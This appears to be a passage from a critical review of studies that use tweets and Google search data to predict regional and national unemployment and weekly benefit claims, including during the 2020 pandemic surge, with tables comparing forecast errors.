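For each area the team computed several features of how people used Twitter:

- **Twitter use:** the number of users living in the area divided by its population. Areas with more users per head had higher unemployment.
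- **Daily rhythm:** the share of weekday tweets sent at certain hours. Areas with more tweets between 8 and 10 in the morning had lower unemployment, and those with more tweets in the afternoon or after midnight had higher unemployment.
- **Language errors:** the share of users who made at least one of about 618 spelling mistakes, such as "con migo" for "conmigo". The list excluded missing accents, abbreviations and regional spellings. More such users went with higher unemployment.
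- **Mentions of work:** the share of tweets containing certain words. Words for jobs and unemployment went with higher unemployment, while "employment" and "economy" went with lower.
- **Diversity of contacts and movement:** how evenly an area's users spread their mentions of other users, or their trips, across other areas.

The diversity measure is an entropy. If pⱼ is the share of an area's contacts that go to area j, and k is the number of areas contacted, then:

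diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log k

An area scores 1 for diversity if it divides its contacts equally among four others, and 0.12 if 97 per cent of its contacts are with one area and 1 per cent are with each of three others. Areas with more diverse contacts tended to have lower unemployment.

The team chose the features in each group that correlated best with unemployment and put six of them into a linear regression. The last column of the next table compares the model's typical error with the error from predicting the average rate for every area.

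| Age group | Adjusted R-squared | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 25 to 44 | 0.52 | 31% |
| Over 44 | 0.26 | 14% |
| All ages | 0.44 | 25% |

The fit is best for young people, who were also the most active on Twitter. A survey cited by Llorente and colleagues found that 86 per cent of Spanish Twitter users were aged 16 to 44. For all ages together, the model's error is only a quarter lower than the error from ignoring regional differences. Even this may overstate the fit, because the team selected the features and measured the fit on the same areas.

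Twitter use, diversity of movement, morning activity and language errors together accounted for 92 per cent of the explained variation in the model for people under 25. Mentions of employment, the feature most directly about work, were not significant for any age group. The model therefore relied on habits that differ between richer and poorer places for many reasons.

Some of these features are hard to interpret. The paper's abstract links more diverse movement to lower unemployment, but the regression coefficient is positive, so areas with more diverse movement had higher youth unemployment when the other features were equal. Language errors are meant to indicate education, but users who made them had posted an average of 145 tweets, compared with 24 for other users. People who tweet more have more chances to make a mistake, so this feature partly measures how much people tweet.

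The team also calculated unemployment in an unusual way, dividing the number of people registered as unemployed by the number of residents aged 16 to 65, including students and others outside the labour force. The result is not comparable with the survey-based unemployment rate.

### Regional differences and changes over time

A model can match regional differences in unemployment very well and still miss a rise over time. Suppose three regions have unemployment rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and people there send 5, 10 and 15 per cent of their tweets at night. Doubling the night-time share gives the unemployment rate exactly, so R-squared is 1. A year later, unemployment has risen to 14, 24 and 34 per cent, but people tweet at the same hours as before. A regression fitted to the new data again has an R-squared of 1, because it adds 4 points to every region's estimate. The first year's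 formula, however, would miss the whole increase.

The Spanish results look much like this example. Llorente and colleagues fitted the same Twitter features to unemployment in months before, during and after the period of the tweets. R-squared stayed near 0.6, with a small dip in summer, even though unemployment changed considerably. They present this as a sign that the result is robust, and it is robust for differences between regions. But features that fit earlier unemployment as well as current unemployment are probably measuring lasting characteristics of the regions.

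The researchers acknowledge that Twitter use and education are unlikely to change fast enough to follow the economy. They thought that daily activity, contacts and movement might do better. Testing this would have required computing the features for each month and comparing their changes with changes in unemployment. In *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) later used tweets in which people disclose that they are unemployed to predict American benefit claims over time, including in individual cities.

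For unemployment among people under 25, the Spanish team tested whether the Twitter features add to what officials already know about regional differences. The share of young people in the population gave an R-squared of 0.24 on its own, the Twitter features gave 0.64, and the two together gave 0.65. The Twitter features therefore reflect much more than the age structure of each area.

The team did not make the same comparison with income or with the previous year's unemployment rate. Income is a plausible alternative predictor because language errors and late-night tweeting may reflect how poor an area is. The steady fit from month to month suggests that the same areas had high unemployment throughout, in which case the previous year's rate alone would probably explain far more than 64 per cent of the differences. Spain published registered unemployment for every municipality each month,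 so that rate was available for all the areas in the study.

### From a good fit to a better forecast

The studies of fit establish that searches and tweets contain information about unemployment. In 2005, nobody had shown that search counts followed any official economic series. The American and German studies also include some early evidence on whether this information helps forecasters.

The German follow-up reported measures of fit as well as one-step-ahead predictions for the 16 months from March 2008 to June 2009. The mean absolute errors below are in percentage points.

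| Model | Adjusted R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Three search groups | 0.943 | 0.354 |
| DAX | 0.887 | 0.314 |
| Ifo indicator | 0.863 | 0.541 |
| Three search groups and DAX | 0.969 | 0.297 |
| Three search groups and Ifo indicator | 0.963 | 0.414 |

Simionescu and Zimmermann conclude that both traditional indicators performed far worse than the three search groups. This is true of the fit, but the DAX stock index had a smaller prediction error than searches. Adding the Ifo indicator to searches improved the fit but made the predictions worse. Adding all three search groups to the DAX reduced the error by 5 per cent. Of two versions that added only two search groups, one reduced the error by 16 per cent and the other increased it by 37 per cent. With 16 predictions, a forecaster could not have known in advance which version to trust.

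None of these German models included the previous month's unemployment. When Ettredge and colleagues added it to their American regressions, the search terms lost their statistical significance. They thought this might be because unemployment had varied so little over the 17 months they studied, and hoped that longer series would give a clearer answer.

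## Forecast tests of the monthly unemployment rate with search data

Later researchers had the longer series that Ettredge and colleagues had hoped for. Google's index begins in January 2004, and by 2011 it covered enough months to estimate a model on one period and test it on another. Those months included the rise in the American unemployment rate from about 5 per cent in late 2007 to about 10 per cent in late 2009.

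### The best of 500 American models

D'Amuri and Marcucci, two economists at the Bank of Italy, ran the largest of these tests. They estimated their models on the 38 months from January 2004 to February 2007, then forecast the seasonally adjusted rate for the 52 months from March 2007 to June 2011, moving the estimation window forward each time. Every model used past values of the unemployment rate. Most also included initial claims, the index of searches for "jobs" (excluding "Steve Jobs"), or both, for the current month or for one or two months earlier.

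Of the models, 264 used search data. Another 128 covered the same years without search data, and these were also run on data going back to 1967, when the claims series begins.

The one-month-ahead forecasts in this test did not use searches from the target month, so models that take same-month searches as an input had to use a predicted search index. The results therefore do not show the full advantage of a nowcaster, who already has that month's searches.

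The next table converts the mean squared errors in the paper's results section to RMSE, in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Best model with searches | Best without, data from 2004 | Best without, data from 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

In forecasts one month ahead, adding search data reduced the RMSE by about 0.02 percentage points compared with the best competing model estimated on the same years, and by less than 0.01 compared with the best one estimated on data from 1967 onward. Both reductions are smaller than the 0.1 point to which the Bureau of Labor Statistics rounds the published rate. The percentage reduction grows with the forecast horizon, from 10 to 20 per cent against the first model and from 4 to 9 per cent against the second.

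The paper's introduction gives larger gains than its results section. In the introduction, the best search model has an MSE of 0.023 one month ahead, 28 per cent below the best rival from the same years. In the results section, its MSE is 0.026, 19 per cent below the rival's 0.032. Both comparisons use the same rival, because 0.023 is 28 per cent below 0.032.

The difference probably arises because the headline figures describe a combined search index, while the main results describe "jobs" alone. In a later check, D'Amuri and Marcucci combined "jobs" with "collect unemployment" and "job center" into one index that captures the variation the three terms share. Three months ahead, this lowered the MSE of the best "jobs" model by 7.2 per cent, from 0.111 to about 0.103. The new MSE is 40 per cent below that of the best competing model estimated over the same years and 22 per cent below that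 of the best one estimated from 1967. The introduction gives the same reductions for that horizon.

According to the abstract, models with searches outperform the traditional ones, but the formal tests of the "jobs" models only partly support this. One month ahead, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 1.47 against the best rival estimated on the same years and 0.29 against the best one estimated from 1967, both below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Three months ahead, the search model was significantly more accurate than the first rival (2.23) but not the second (1.13). Because the test has little power, it remains unclear whether searches improve on a model with four decades of data.

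Their model confidence sets cover all the models, not just the winners. One month ahead, 116 of the 128 models estimated from 1967 remained in the set, but only 37 of the 264 search models did. A forecaster choosing a search model in 2007, without knowing the results, would have been much more likely to end up with a poor one. The combined index did far better. When it replaced "jobs", only nine models remained in the set, and seven of them used searches.

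The search models also had an advantage in the ranking because there were more of them. Even if search data were useless, the best of 264 search models would tend to beat the best of 128 others by chance. The top models also differed little in accuracy. In forecasts one month ahead, the top 15 all had MSEs between 0.026 and 0.028, and the best model estimated on data from 1967 onward ranked seventh.

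### Gains concentrated in the recession

D'Amuri and Marcucci repeated the test on two shorter periods. The first starts in October 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the second in July 2009, just after the recession ended. Both run to June 2011. The table compares one-month-ahead results with those of the best model estimated on data from 1967 onward.

| Test period | Reduction in RMSE | Diebold–Mariano statistic | Search models among the survivors |
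|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 – June 2011 | 4% | 0.29 | 37 of 162 |
| October 2008 – June 2011 | 19% | 2.05 | 14 of 18 |
| July 2009 – June 2011 | 6% | 0.54 | 35 of 162 |

The strongest evidence for using search data comes from the test that starts at the worst point of the crisis. In that test, the rival models estimated on data from 1967 onward predicted too little unemployment, while those estimated on data from 2004 onward predicted too much.

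The best model was different in each test period. All three best models combined searches with initial claims, but they used values from one month earlier in the full test, from the current month in the test starting in October 2008, and from two months earlier in the last test. The best model in the full test ranked eighth in the second. The reported gains therefore come from models that nobody could have identified beforehand.

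### Checks with other search terms and in the states

D'Amuri and Marcucci used an unrelated search term, "dos", as a placebo. It can refer to the Department of State or an old computer operating system. They found it with Google Correlate, a tool that looked for the searches most similar to a given series. From January 2004 to February 2007, "dos" had a correlation of 0.98 with the unemployment rate, but it failed as a predictor afterwards.

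This shows how easily a meaningless term can fit three years of data, but it supports the use of "jobs" less than it seems to. Unemployment mostly fell during those three years, so the closest match was bound to be a term that was losing popularity. Such a term had no reason to recover when unemployment rose in 2008, whereas even a mediocre term about work had reason to.

The two other job-related terms also show that a close fit does not guarantee good forecasts. "Collect unemployment" and "job center" had correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 with the unemployment rate over the whole period, but neither term on its own ever produced a model that forecast better than the best one estimated from 1967.

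D'Amuri and Marcucci also ran all 520 models for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of the five best models for each, 70 per cent used search data when forecasting one month ahead, 62 per cent two months ahead and 39 per cent three months ahead. Roughly 51 per cent of all the models used search data, so it appeared among the best models more often than chance would predict at one and two months, and less often at three. In the national forecasts, by contrast, the advantage of search data grew with the horizon.

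### Professional forecasters and employers' expectations

Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 30 economists for forecasts, including one for the quarter's average unemployment rate. D'Amuri and Marcucci compared the unemployment forecasts with those from their own models over the 17 quarters from the second quarter of 2007 to the second quarter of 2011. To match what the economists knew, they combined the official rate for the first month of each quarter with model forecasts for the other two.

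D'Amuri and Marcucci's search model had an MSE about two-thirds below that of the economists' median forecast, a reduction of about 42 per cent in RMSE. The economists had repeatedly underpredicted unemployment during the recession. But the search model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best models without search data on the Diebold–Mariano test, so a forecaster might have beaten the economists without any Google data. The comparison with the economists also favours the models, because D'Amuri and Marcucci chose them for their accuracy over much the same period, while the economists had to make their forecasts in advance.

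*The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2017), the journal version, added stronger competitors, including surveys of consumers and employers and a measure of economic policy uncertainty. Models with search data beat most of them, and their relative accuracy again improved with the forecast horizon. At short horizons, however, models that used employers' expectations over a longer period were more accurate, which matters for nowcasting because it has the shortest horizon. The search models did especially well at the start of the recession, and their relative accuracy levelled off afterwards.

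### A simpler test over a longer period

Tuhkuri tested one model rather than choosing among hundreds. It was the autoregressive model described earlier, with and without an index of searches for 13 phrases about unemployment benefits. The test covered January 2008 to October 2014, two and a half years longer than the Bank of Italy test. The table shows how much the search index reduced the mean absolute percentage error. Negative values mean it made forecasts worse.

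| Target | All months | Recession months |
|---|---|---|
| Current month | 4% | 18% |
| 1 month ahead | 7% | 35% |
| 2 months ahead | −4% | 5% |
| 3 months ahead | −6% | about −25% |
| 4 months ahead | −17% | about −35% |
| 5 months ahead | −13% | – |
| 6 months ahead | 10% | – |

The only improvement that was statistically significant at any usual level was in forecasts one month ahead during the recession, where the average error fell by 35 per cent, from 11.7 to 7.7 per cent of the actual unemployment rate.

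These averages imply that adding search data made nowcasts slightly worse outside the recession. With search data, the average error fell from 4.58 to 4.38 per cent over all 82 months, and from 7.17 to 5.88 per cent in the recession. Without the 18 recession months, the average error is about 3.9 per cent for the model without searches and 4.0 per cent for the model with them. These figures are approximate because Tuhkuri's recession averages also include December 2007, but including it is very unlikely to reverse the result. For forecasts one month ahead, the same calculation gives about 6.4 per cent without searches and 6.8 per cent with them.

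The search index in Tuhkuri's model picked up the first surge in unemployment, but the model's monthly predictions were too low immediately afterwards. Tuhkuri suggests that it missed people who stayed out of work for a long time. This makes sense because the index measures searches about benefits. Someone in the tenth month of unemployment has less reason to look up how to claim than a newly laid-off worker, although both count equally in the unemployment rate.

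In the forecast test, the index did not consistently improve forecasts more than one month ahead, even though its correlation with the unemployment rate was higher six months later (0.92) than in the current month (0.87). That difference suggests a six-month lead, but the data contain only one large rise and fall in unemployment, and searches happened to peak about six months before the first surge.

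To avoid relying on a single national episode, Tuhkuri also fitted a model to 5,900 monthly observations from the 50 states, where unemployment rose at different times. The search index remained significant, but a one-point rise in it was associated with an unemployment rate about 0.18 per cent higher, 40 per cent of the national effect. Tuhkuri did not run a forecast test on the states, so this result concerns only the model's fit.

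Tuhkuri attributes the larger headline gains in D'Amuri and Marcucci's Bank of Italy study partly to their choice of the best of 500 models. But Tuhkuri's nowcasting gain of 4 per cent equals the reduction in RMSE that they found one month ahead against models estimated from 1967. Tuhkuri's search model was much less accurate, however. At an unemployment rate of 8 per cent, it missed by about 0.35 points on average, around twice the error of the Bank of Italy models without search data. Much of Tuhkuri's error was probably seasonal.

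The two do disagree about longer horizons, and a third study supports Tuhkuri. Maas forecast the American rate in real time, adding a summary of many other economic series to the weekly searches and claims. Almost all the models beat an autoregressive benchmark at every horizon, but the best combination of predictors varied with the horizon. The best models became less accurate as the horizon lengthened. At the shortest horizons they had a lower RMSE than the forecasts D'Amuri and Marcucci published in 2017, so weekly data may help most with the nowcast.

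### Tests in other countries

In Europe, Smith tested search data as a predictor of British unemployment. *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe* (Barreira, Godinho and Melo, 2013) applied the same procedure to four countries. *Can Google searches help nowcast and forecast unemployment rates* (Pavlicek and Kristoufek, 2014) covered the Visegrad Group of central European countries. The table also includes the Dutch nowcasts by Smeekes and Wijler.

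| Country | Study | Target | Test period | Benchmark | Effect of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Smith | Three-month change in unemployment | January 2009 – November 2014 | Same change as in the last figure | RMSE 8% lower |
| Portugal | Barreira and colleagues | Monthly change in the rate | September 2010 – August 2013 | AR | RMSE 10% lower |
| Spain | Barreira and colleagues | Monthly change in the rate | September 2010 – August 2013 | AR | RMSE 28% higher |
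| France and Italy | Barreira and colleagues | Change in the rate | Up to three years to August 2013 | AR | More accurate, but not equally in all periods |
| Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia | Pavlicek and Kristoufek | Monthly change in the unadjusted rate | January – December 2013 | AR with 12 lags | More accurate, significant at 5% |
| Netherlands | Smeekes and Wijler | Monthly unemployment | 64 months | AR | MSE lower for all but one method, not significant |

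**United Kingdom.** Smith's index combined searches for "redundancy" with 20 related terms. It was about as accurate as the best of eight indicators from surveys of businesses and consumers, and its main advantage was speed. British unemployment figures come out six to seven weeks after the month they cover, so Smith made eight weekly nowcasts for each month, starting on the eighth day of that month.

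In the third and fourth weeks, nowcasts using searches for "redundancy" alone had an RMSE 7 and 10 per cent below the benchmark's. None of the survey indicators beat the benchmark in those weeks, because the latest surveys still described the month before. Surveys for the current month arrived in the fifth week and were then about as accurate as searches, so searches had given much the same information about two weeks earlier. The official figures improved accuracy more than either, with the benchmark's own error falling by 37 per cent when the rate for the preceding month came out, shortly before the seventh nowcast.

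**Portugal and Spain.** Barreira and colleagues used searches for the word "unemployment" in each country's language. They tested two versions of the model on five overlapping periods, which gave ten comparisons for each country. Adding the search data improved the forecasts in eight of the ten comparisons for Portugal, usually by 10 to 17 per cent, but made them worse in eight of the ten for Spain, in one case by 51 per cent.

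Barreira and colleagues estimated the Spanish models on as few as 17 months of data, and they warn that this may be too few. They discarded everything before March 2009 because a test detected a sudden change in February 2009. The two improvements in the Spanish forecasts are also hard to trust, because the search terms were not significant in the estimation period in either case.

**The Visegrad countries.** Pavlicek and Kristoufek compared an autoregressive model with a vector autoregression that also included searches for "job" or "work" in each language. Adding searches significantly improved the forecasts in all four countries. However, the test covered only the 12 months of 2013, and the unemployment equation had 25 coefficients estimated from nine years of data. Pavlicek and Kristoufek also assumed that each month's unemployment rate was available immediately, although they put the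 real delay at about three months.

For nowcasts that include that delay, Pavlicek and Kristoufek report only measures of fit. Adding current and past searches raised the adjusted R-squared by about a third in three countries and by slightly less in Poland. Searches Granger-caused unemployment in three of the four countries, but unemployment also Granger-caused searches. In Tuhkuri's American data, Granger causality ran only from searches to unemployment. The central European search terms are about looking for work, which people may do more after unemployment rises, while Tuhkuri's are about claiming benefits.

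Simionescu and Zimmermann describe this research less favourably, saying that searches helped only in the Czech Republic and Hungary. They may have used a different version of the study. Either way, twelve months are too few to settle whether the method works in Poland and Slovakia.

According to Barreira and colleagues, Fondeur and Karamé found that search data improved forecasts of French youth unemployment. Forecasts for other age groups improved less. The Spanish study of tweets by region also found the best fit for young people. A likely reason in both cases is that young people use the internet more.

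Tuhkuri's earlier study of Finland found larger gains from search data than the American study did. According to the Living Library, a website that collects summaries of research, search data lowered the mean absolute error by 10 per cent for the current month and improved predictions three months ahead by 39 per cent. In Tuhkuri's American test, searches made forecasts three months ahead worse, so it is unsafe to assume that a lead time found in one country applies in another.

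### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in results comes from how hard unemployment was to predict during the test. An autoregressive model mostly continues the recent path, so its errors are small when unemployment stays on that path, and search data can add little except noise. Search data can correct the model's forecasts when layoffs surge and those forecasts lag behind the actual rate.

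The results for Portugal and Spain fit this explanation well. From September 2010 to August 2011, the Portuguese benchmark had an RMSE of only 0.08 points, and adding search data raised this by 4 per cent. In the following year its RMSE was 0.17 points, and search data reduced this by 16 per cent. The Spanish benchmark's error was only 0.09 to 0.10 points in every period, even though Spain had the deeper unemployment crisis. Spanish unemployment rose steeply but steadily, so each month's change was a good guide to the next. Search data seem to help when unemployment changes unexpectedly, not whenever it is high or rising.

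Other fast indicators show the same pattern. In Britain, the best survey indicator for 2009–2011, which came from recruitment agencies, had an RMSE 21 per cent below Smith's benchmark. In 2012–2014 its RMSE was 10 per cent above the benchmark. The search index was steadier, with an RMSE 12 per cent below the benchmark in the first period and 2 per cent below it in the second.

**Benchmarks.** Part of that British decline comes from the benchmark, which repeated the last change in unemployment. Against an autoregressive model with two lags, the search index reduced the RMSE by 6 per cent in the first three years and by 4 per cent in the next three. The simple benchmark became much harder to beat, while the gain over the autoregressive model hardly changed.

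Search data improve a forecast less when the benchmark already includes other timely data. Daily Research News Online describes a Bank of England study of searches for "JSA", short for Jobseeker's Allowance, then the main British unemployment benefit. These searches predicted unemployment more accurately than a survey of consumers' expectations of unemployment, but less accurately than the official count of benefit claimants, which came out the following month. The search data were free and available sooner.

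The search term "JSA" did not last as a predictor. In Smith's data, which run to November 2014, it improved on the benchmark by only 1 per cent, and more searches for it were associated with lower unemployment. Smith had warned against relying on one term, particularly the name of a benefit that a government can change.

Search terms about benefits are less likely to pick up employed people looking for new jobs, but they respond to news about benefits. Tuhkuri's index jumped in July 2010, when Congress extended unemployment benefits, and again when the extension ended. After adjusting for those two jumps, Tuhkuri found gains about a tenth larger, which would raise the nowcasting gain from 4.3 to about 4.8 per cent.

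Combining several terms reduces the dependence on any one of them, and the three-term index was the most accurate in the Bank of Italy test. For *In Search of a Job*, Borup and Schütte (2019) used Google's own algorithms to find queries related to "jobs" and built 172 search variables, which strongly predicted American employment growth from 2004 to 2019 at both short and long horizons. Employment growth differs from the unemployment rate, since people can leave the labour force without finding work. Still, the result suggests that some of the weak long-range forecasts elsewhere may come from using too few terms.

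Researchers who try many search terms are likely to keep those that happen to work in their data. Pavlicek and Kristoufek chose the Hungarian word "állás" over the more literal "munka" because it gave better results. Barreira and colleagues compared several terms in each country using data up to December 2012, which includes most of the months they later used to test their forecasts. Such choices make the reported gains somewhat too large, although the Spanish results were poor even with this advantage.

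Selection can also happen between studies. Barreira and colleagues note that researchers who get good results from an exciting new data source are more likely to continue and try to publish. They therefore chose four neighbouring countries in advance and reported the results for all of them. They would have published another clear success if they had studied only Portugal, but might never have written a paper if they had studied only Spain.

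## Predicting weekly benefit claims from searches, before and during the 2020 pandemic

Search data are better suited to nowcasting weekly initial claims than the monthly unemployment rate. People who look up how to file a claim are often about to file one, and a weekly series gives researchers more than four times as many observations. However, a nowcast that uses the whole week's searches arrives only about three days before the official count.

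### Search categories added to last week's claims

Varian and Choi, two economists at Google, made the first well-known attempt in *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits* (2009). They first forecast claims from past claims alone. Adding Google's indices for whole categories of searches reduced the mean absolute error of one-week-ahead forecasts by 15.74 per cent.

According to slides for a later talk by Choi and Varian, one search category covered jobs and the other, "Welfare & Unemployment", included searches for food stamps and Social Security offices as well as unemployment benefits. The test lasted only 24 weeks, from 18 January to 27 June 2009, and the United States was in recession throughout.

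Choi and Varian (2012), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, used a longer series and got a less favourable result. Their benchmark predicts the logarithm of seasonally adjusted claims from the previous week's value, with a coefficient of 0.98, so its forecast is almost the same as last week's figure. Adding the two search categories raised R-squared from 0.961 to 0.962 for January 2004 to July 2011. In out-of-sample forecasts, adding them raised the mean absolute error from 3.37 to 3.68 per cent. That is a 9 per cent increase, though the paper reports 5.95 per cent.

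During the recession, from December 2007 to June 2009, adding search data reduced the forecast error from 3.98 to 3.44 per cent, an improvement of 13.6 per cent. In the other weeks, it must have increased the error by more than 9 per cent on average.

Choi and Varian also looked at four turning points, where claims changed direction. Using searches reduced the error by 22 per cent around the peak in spring 2009 and by 12 per cent in the winter of 2009–2010, but by only 1 per cent in July 2010 and 3 per cent in early 2011. They picked out these turning points on a chart of the finished series, so a forecaster at the time would not have known when to rely on the searches.

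The paper concludes that search data tend to improve simple models by 5 to 20 per cent. Its examples for car sales and consumer confidence fit that range, but its example for claims does so only in the recession.

### Letting the model choose the search terms

Google's categories mix useful searches with irrelevant ones. The alternative is to select a model's predictors from many separate terms, but many terms fit by accident. Choi and Varian collected the 1,000 searches that correlated most closely with the monthly unemployment rate. The top 60 included "error code 0" and "hacker news", with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Models that started from 29 terms about the labour market predicted much better than models that started from those 60.

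Scott and Varian (2013), in *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, automated the choice of search terms and applied their method to initial claims. Their model combines a structural time-series model of how claims normally develop, usually with a trend and a seasonal pattern, with a regression on the current week's searches. The regression uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives every search term some probability of having a coefficient of exactly zero. The program then draws thousands of models, each with its own small set of terms, choosing models that fit the data well more often, and averages their predictions to produce the nowcast. If, to take invented figures, "file for unemployment" appeared in 90 per cent of the draws and "resume" in 5 per cent, the first term would contribute to almost all of the predictions being averaged and the second to very few.

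Yi, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Unemployment Using Internet Search Data via PRISM*, tested this model against their own. PRISM predicts claims without seasonal adjustment, and it works in two stages:

1. It splits the past 700 weeks of claims into a seasonal part and a seasonally adjusted part.
2. It runs a penalised regression on both parts for each of the past 52 weeks and on this week's searches for 25 terms related to unemployment.

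The regression uses a rolling window of three years, in which a year-old observation counts less than half as much as the latest one.

Yi and colleagues also ran PRISM without searches. The table converts their figures into numbers of claims.

| Period | Target | RMSE without searches | RMSE with searches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2016 | Current week | 32,700 | 24,900 | 24% |
| 2007–2016 | One week ahead | 33,100 | 30,100 | 9% |
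| 2017–2019 | Current week | 15,400 | 13,900 | 10% |
| 2017–2019 | One week ahead | 15,900 | 15,400 | 3% |

All four reductions are statistically significant. The nowcasting gain was more than twice as large in the decade that included the financial crisis as in the calm years after it. In those calm years, search data reduced the typical nowcast error by about 1,500 claims.

The later period is also the cleaner test, because Yi and colleagues say they froze the method at the end of 2016. But they took the list of 25 search terms from Google in January 2018, so a forecaster in 2007 could not have had it, and only the last two years are fully out of sample.

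In the first period, Scott and Varian's model had an RMSE 41 per cent below that of a naive forecast that repeats last week's count. In 2017–2019 its RMSE was only 8 per cent below the naive forecast's, while that of PRISM without search data was 45 per cent below. Yi and colleagues ran Scott and Varian's model on its default settings, which may have increased its error. Even so, in ordinary years, modelling seasonal patterns well improved accuracy far more than search data did.

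### Why March 2020 was a different test

Unadjusted claims were about 215,000 a week in February 2020. They reached 251,000 in the week ending 14 March, 2.9 million the next week and 5.8 million the week after. The highest weekly count in the previous two decades was just under 1 million.

An autoregressive model could not predict the 2020 surge from past claims, because the surge came from the virus and the response to it. Searches could in principle reveal the surge as it happened, so these weeks became the standard test for search data and later for tweets. Models also had to extrapolate, because they had learned the relation between searches and claims from weeks with fewer than a million claims.

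The surge also disrupted seasonal adjustment. The Department of Labor multiplied the raw count by a seasonal factor. This added more than 600,000 claims in the week ending 28 March 2020 (Larson and Sinclair, 2020, *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*), compared with 31,000 in the corresponding week of 2019. Most forecasters of the surge therefore preferred the raw count, and the department switched to an additive adjustment later that year.

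### A forecast published before the release

Most of the evidence on the pandemic comes from models that researchers ran afterwards, but at least one forecast came out before the official figure. On 23 March 2020, three days before the release, Williams (2020) predicted in *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims using Google Searches* that claims for the week ending 21 March would exceed 1.6 million.

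Williams, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used a simple model that related unadjusted claims to the same week's searches for "unemployment office" and to the week of the year. The model left out past claims because versions with lags were slower to pick up sharp increases. For 2004 to mid-March 2020, its adjusted R-squared was 0.82 and its RMSE was 48,000.

The actual count was 2.9 million, so the forecast was about 45 per cent too low. The error of 1.3 million was 27 times the model's past RMSE, and a reader could not have expected one that large from the model's earlier record. Searches rose about sevenfold during the week and the prediction rose by nearly as much, but claims rose almost twelvefold. Williams did warn against extrapolating so far beyond past experience.

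The forecast was still valuable because it predicted, before any national figure was available, that claims would be about twice the previous record. A model based on past claims would have predicted another week of around 250,000.

### Learning from other states and other disasters

No earlier national episode was comparable, so several researchers looked for smaller ones to learn from. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner used searches for "file for unemployment" in each state. Google lets a user compare only five places at a time, so they included California in every request and rescaled the other states' indices to match it, making them comparable across the country.

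In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Aaronson and colleagues used past hurricanes to estimate how searches and claims move together after a sudden shock, because a hurricane puts many people in one area out of work within days. They then applied that relation to the national surge in searches. Larson and Sinclair describe both methods but do not report how accurate either was.

Two other studies examine the relation after the claims data were published, so neither result is a forecast. Tian and Goetz (2020), in *Google Searches Predict Initial Unemployment Insurance Claims*, show that searches rose before filings as layoffs spread from state to state. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment* (2020) reports that metropolitan areas with more searches about unemployment also had more people claiming benefits. Both results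 make it less likely that the national surge in searches merely reflected people reading the news.

### Emergency declarations against searches

Larson and Sinclair tried a source of information that has nothing to do with the internet, the date on which each state declared an emergency. Washington was first, on 29 February, and West Virginia last, on 16 March. Claims rose steeply after the declaration everywhere, so the early states gave a preview of the later ones. The model works as follows:

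1. Divide each state's weekly claims by its claims in the week ending 15 February.
2. Estimate the average of this ratio for states one week after their declaration, two weeks after, and so on.
3. Apply those averages to every state according to its own date, convert them back into claims and add up the states.
4. Scale the total by the percentage by which the model misses the latest known week.

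In the final estimates, claims were about 17 times their February level one week after a state declared an emergency, 29 times after two weeks and 35 times after three. Claims in states that declared early helped to predict claims in states that declared later. New York, for example, declared an emergency a week before Texas, so its claims helped to predict those in Texas a week later.

The table compares this model with two that use searches for "unemployment" and one that uses only past claims. Larson and Sinclair ran all four models afterwards, but gave each only the data a forecaster would have had on the Thursday of the week being predicted, a week before the release. The search models therefore had search data for all of the previous week and for Sunday and Monday of the current week. A negative error means the prediction was too low.

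| Week ending | Claims (millions) | Declaration dates | Searches, by state | Searches, national | AR, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0.25 | −20% | −20% | −20% | −16% |
| 21 March | 2.90 | −90% | −91% | −80% | −91% |
| 28 March | 5.82 | −27% | −50% | −36% | −71% |
| 4 April | 6.20 | 4% | 49% | 22% | −25% |
| 11 April | 4.97 | 16% | 9% | −60% | 6% |
| 18 April | 4.27 | 4% | 28% | 48% | −1% |
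| 25 April | 3.49 | −14% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 May | 2.85 | 8% | 16% | 30% | 6% |
| 9 May | 2.35 | 16% | 11% | −14% | 6% |
| 16 May | 2.17 | 10% | 0% | 26% | −5% |
| Mean absolute error (millions) | | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.93 |

Every model missed the first jump in claims. For the next two weeks, the model using declaration dates was by far the most accurate, and from 11 April the AR model usually was. Over all ten weeks, the declarations model was significantly more accurate than both search models, but not significantly more accurate than the AR model.

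Its lead over the AR model comes entirely from the weeks ending 28 March and 4 April. In the other eight weeks its mean absolute error was about 610,000, against 450,000 for the AR model. The preview also depended on few cases, since 40 of the 52 states and territories declared an emergency in the same week and only eight did so earlier. Larson and Sinclair published the method in June, when they already knew how claims had developed, and a forecaster might not have thought of it in March.

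The national search model beat the AR model in the three weeks when claims were surging, but did badly afterwards because the relation between searches and claims kept changing. In the state model, the sum of the coefficients on current and previous searches fell from 3.2 at the end of March to 1.2 by mid-May, so the same rise in searches implied less than half the rise in claims. New benefit programmes may have contributed by giving people other reasons to search. Adding past claims to the national search model lowered its mean absolute error only slightly, to 1.28 million.

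### What a full week of searches adds

Larson and Sinclair's search models used one search term and two days of searches from the current week. Yi and colleagues tested two models, PRISM and Scott and Varian's, on the same surge in claims, using 25 terms and the whole week's searches. The two studies' results are roughly comparable for the weeks ending 21 March, 28 March and 4 April when both are converted to RMSE.

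| Model | Current week's searches | RMSE (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AR, national | None | 2.97 |
| Last week's count repeated | None | 2.36 |
| One search term, national | Sunday and Monday | 1.96 |
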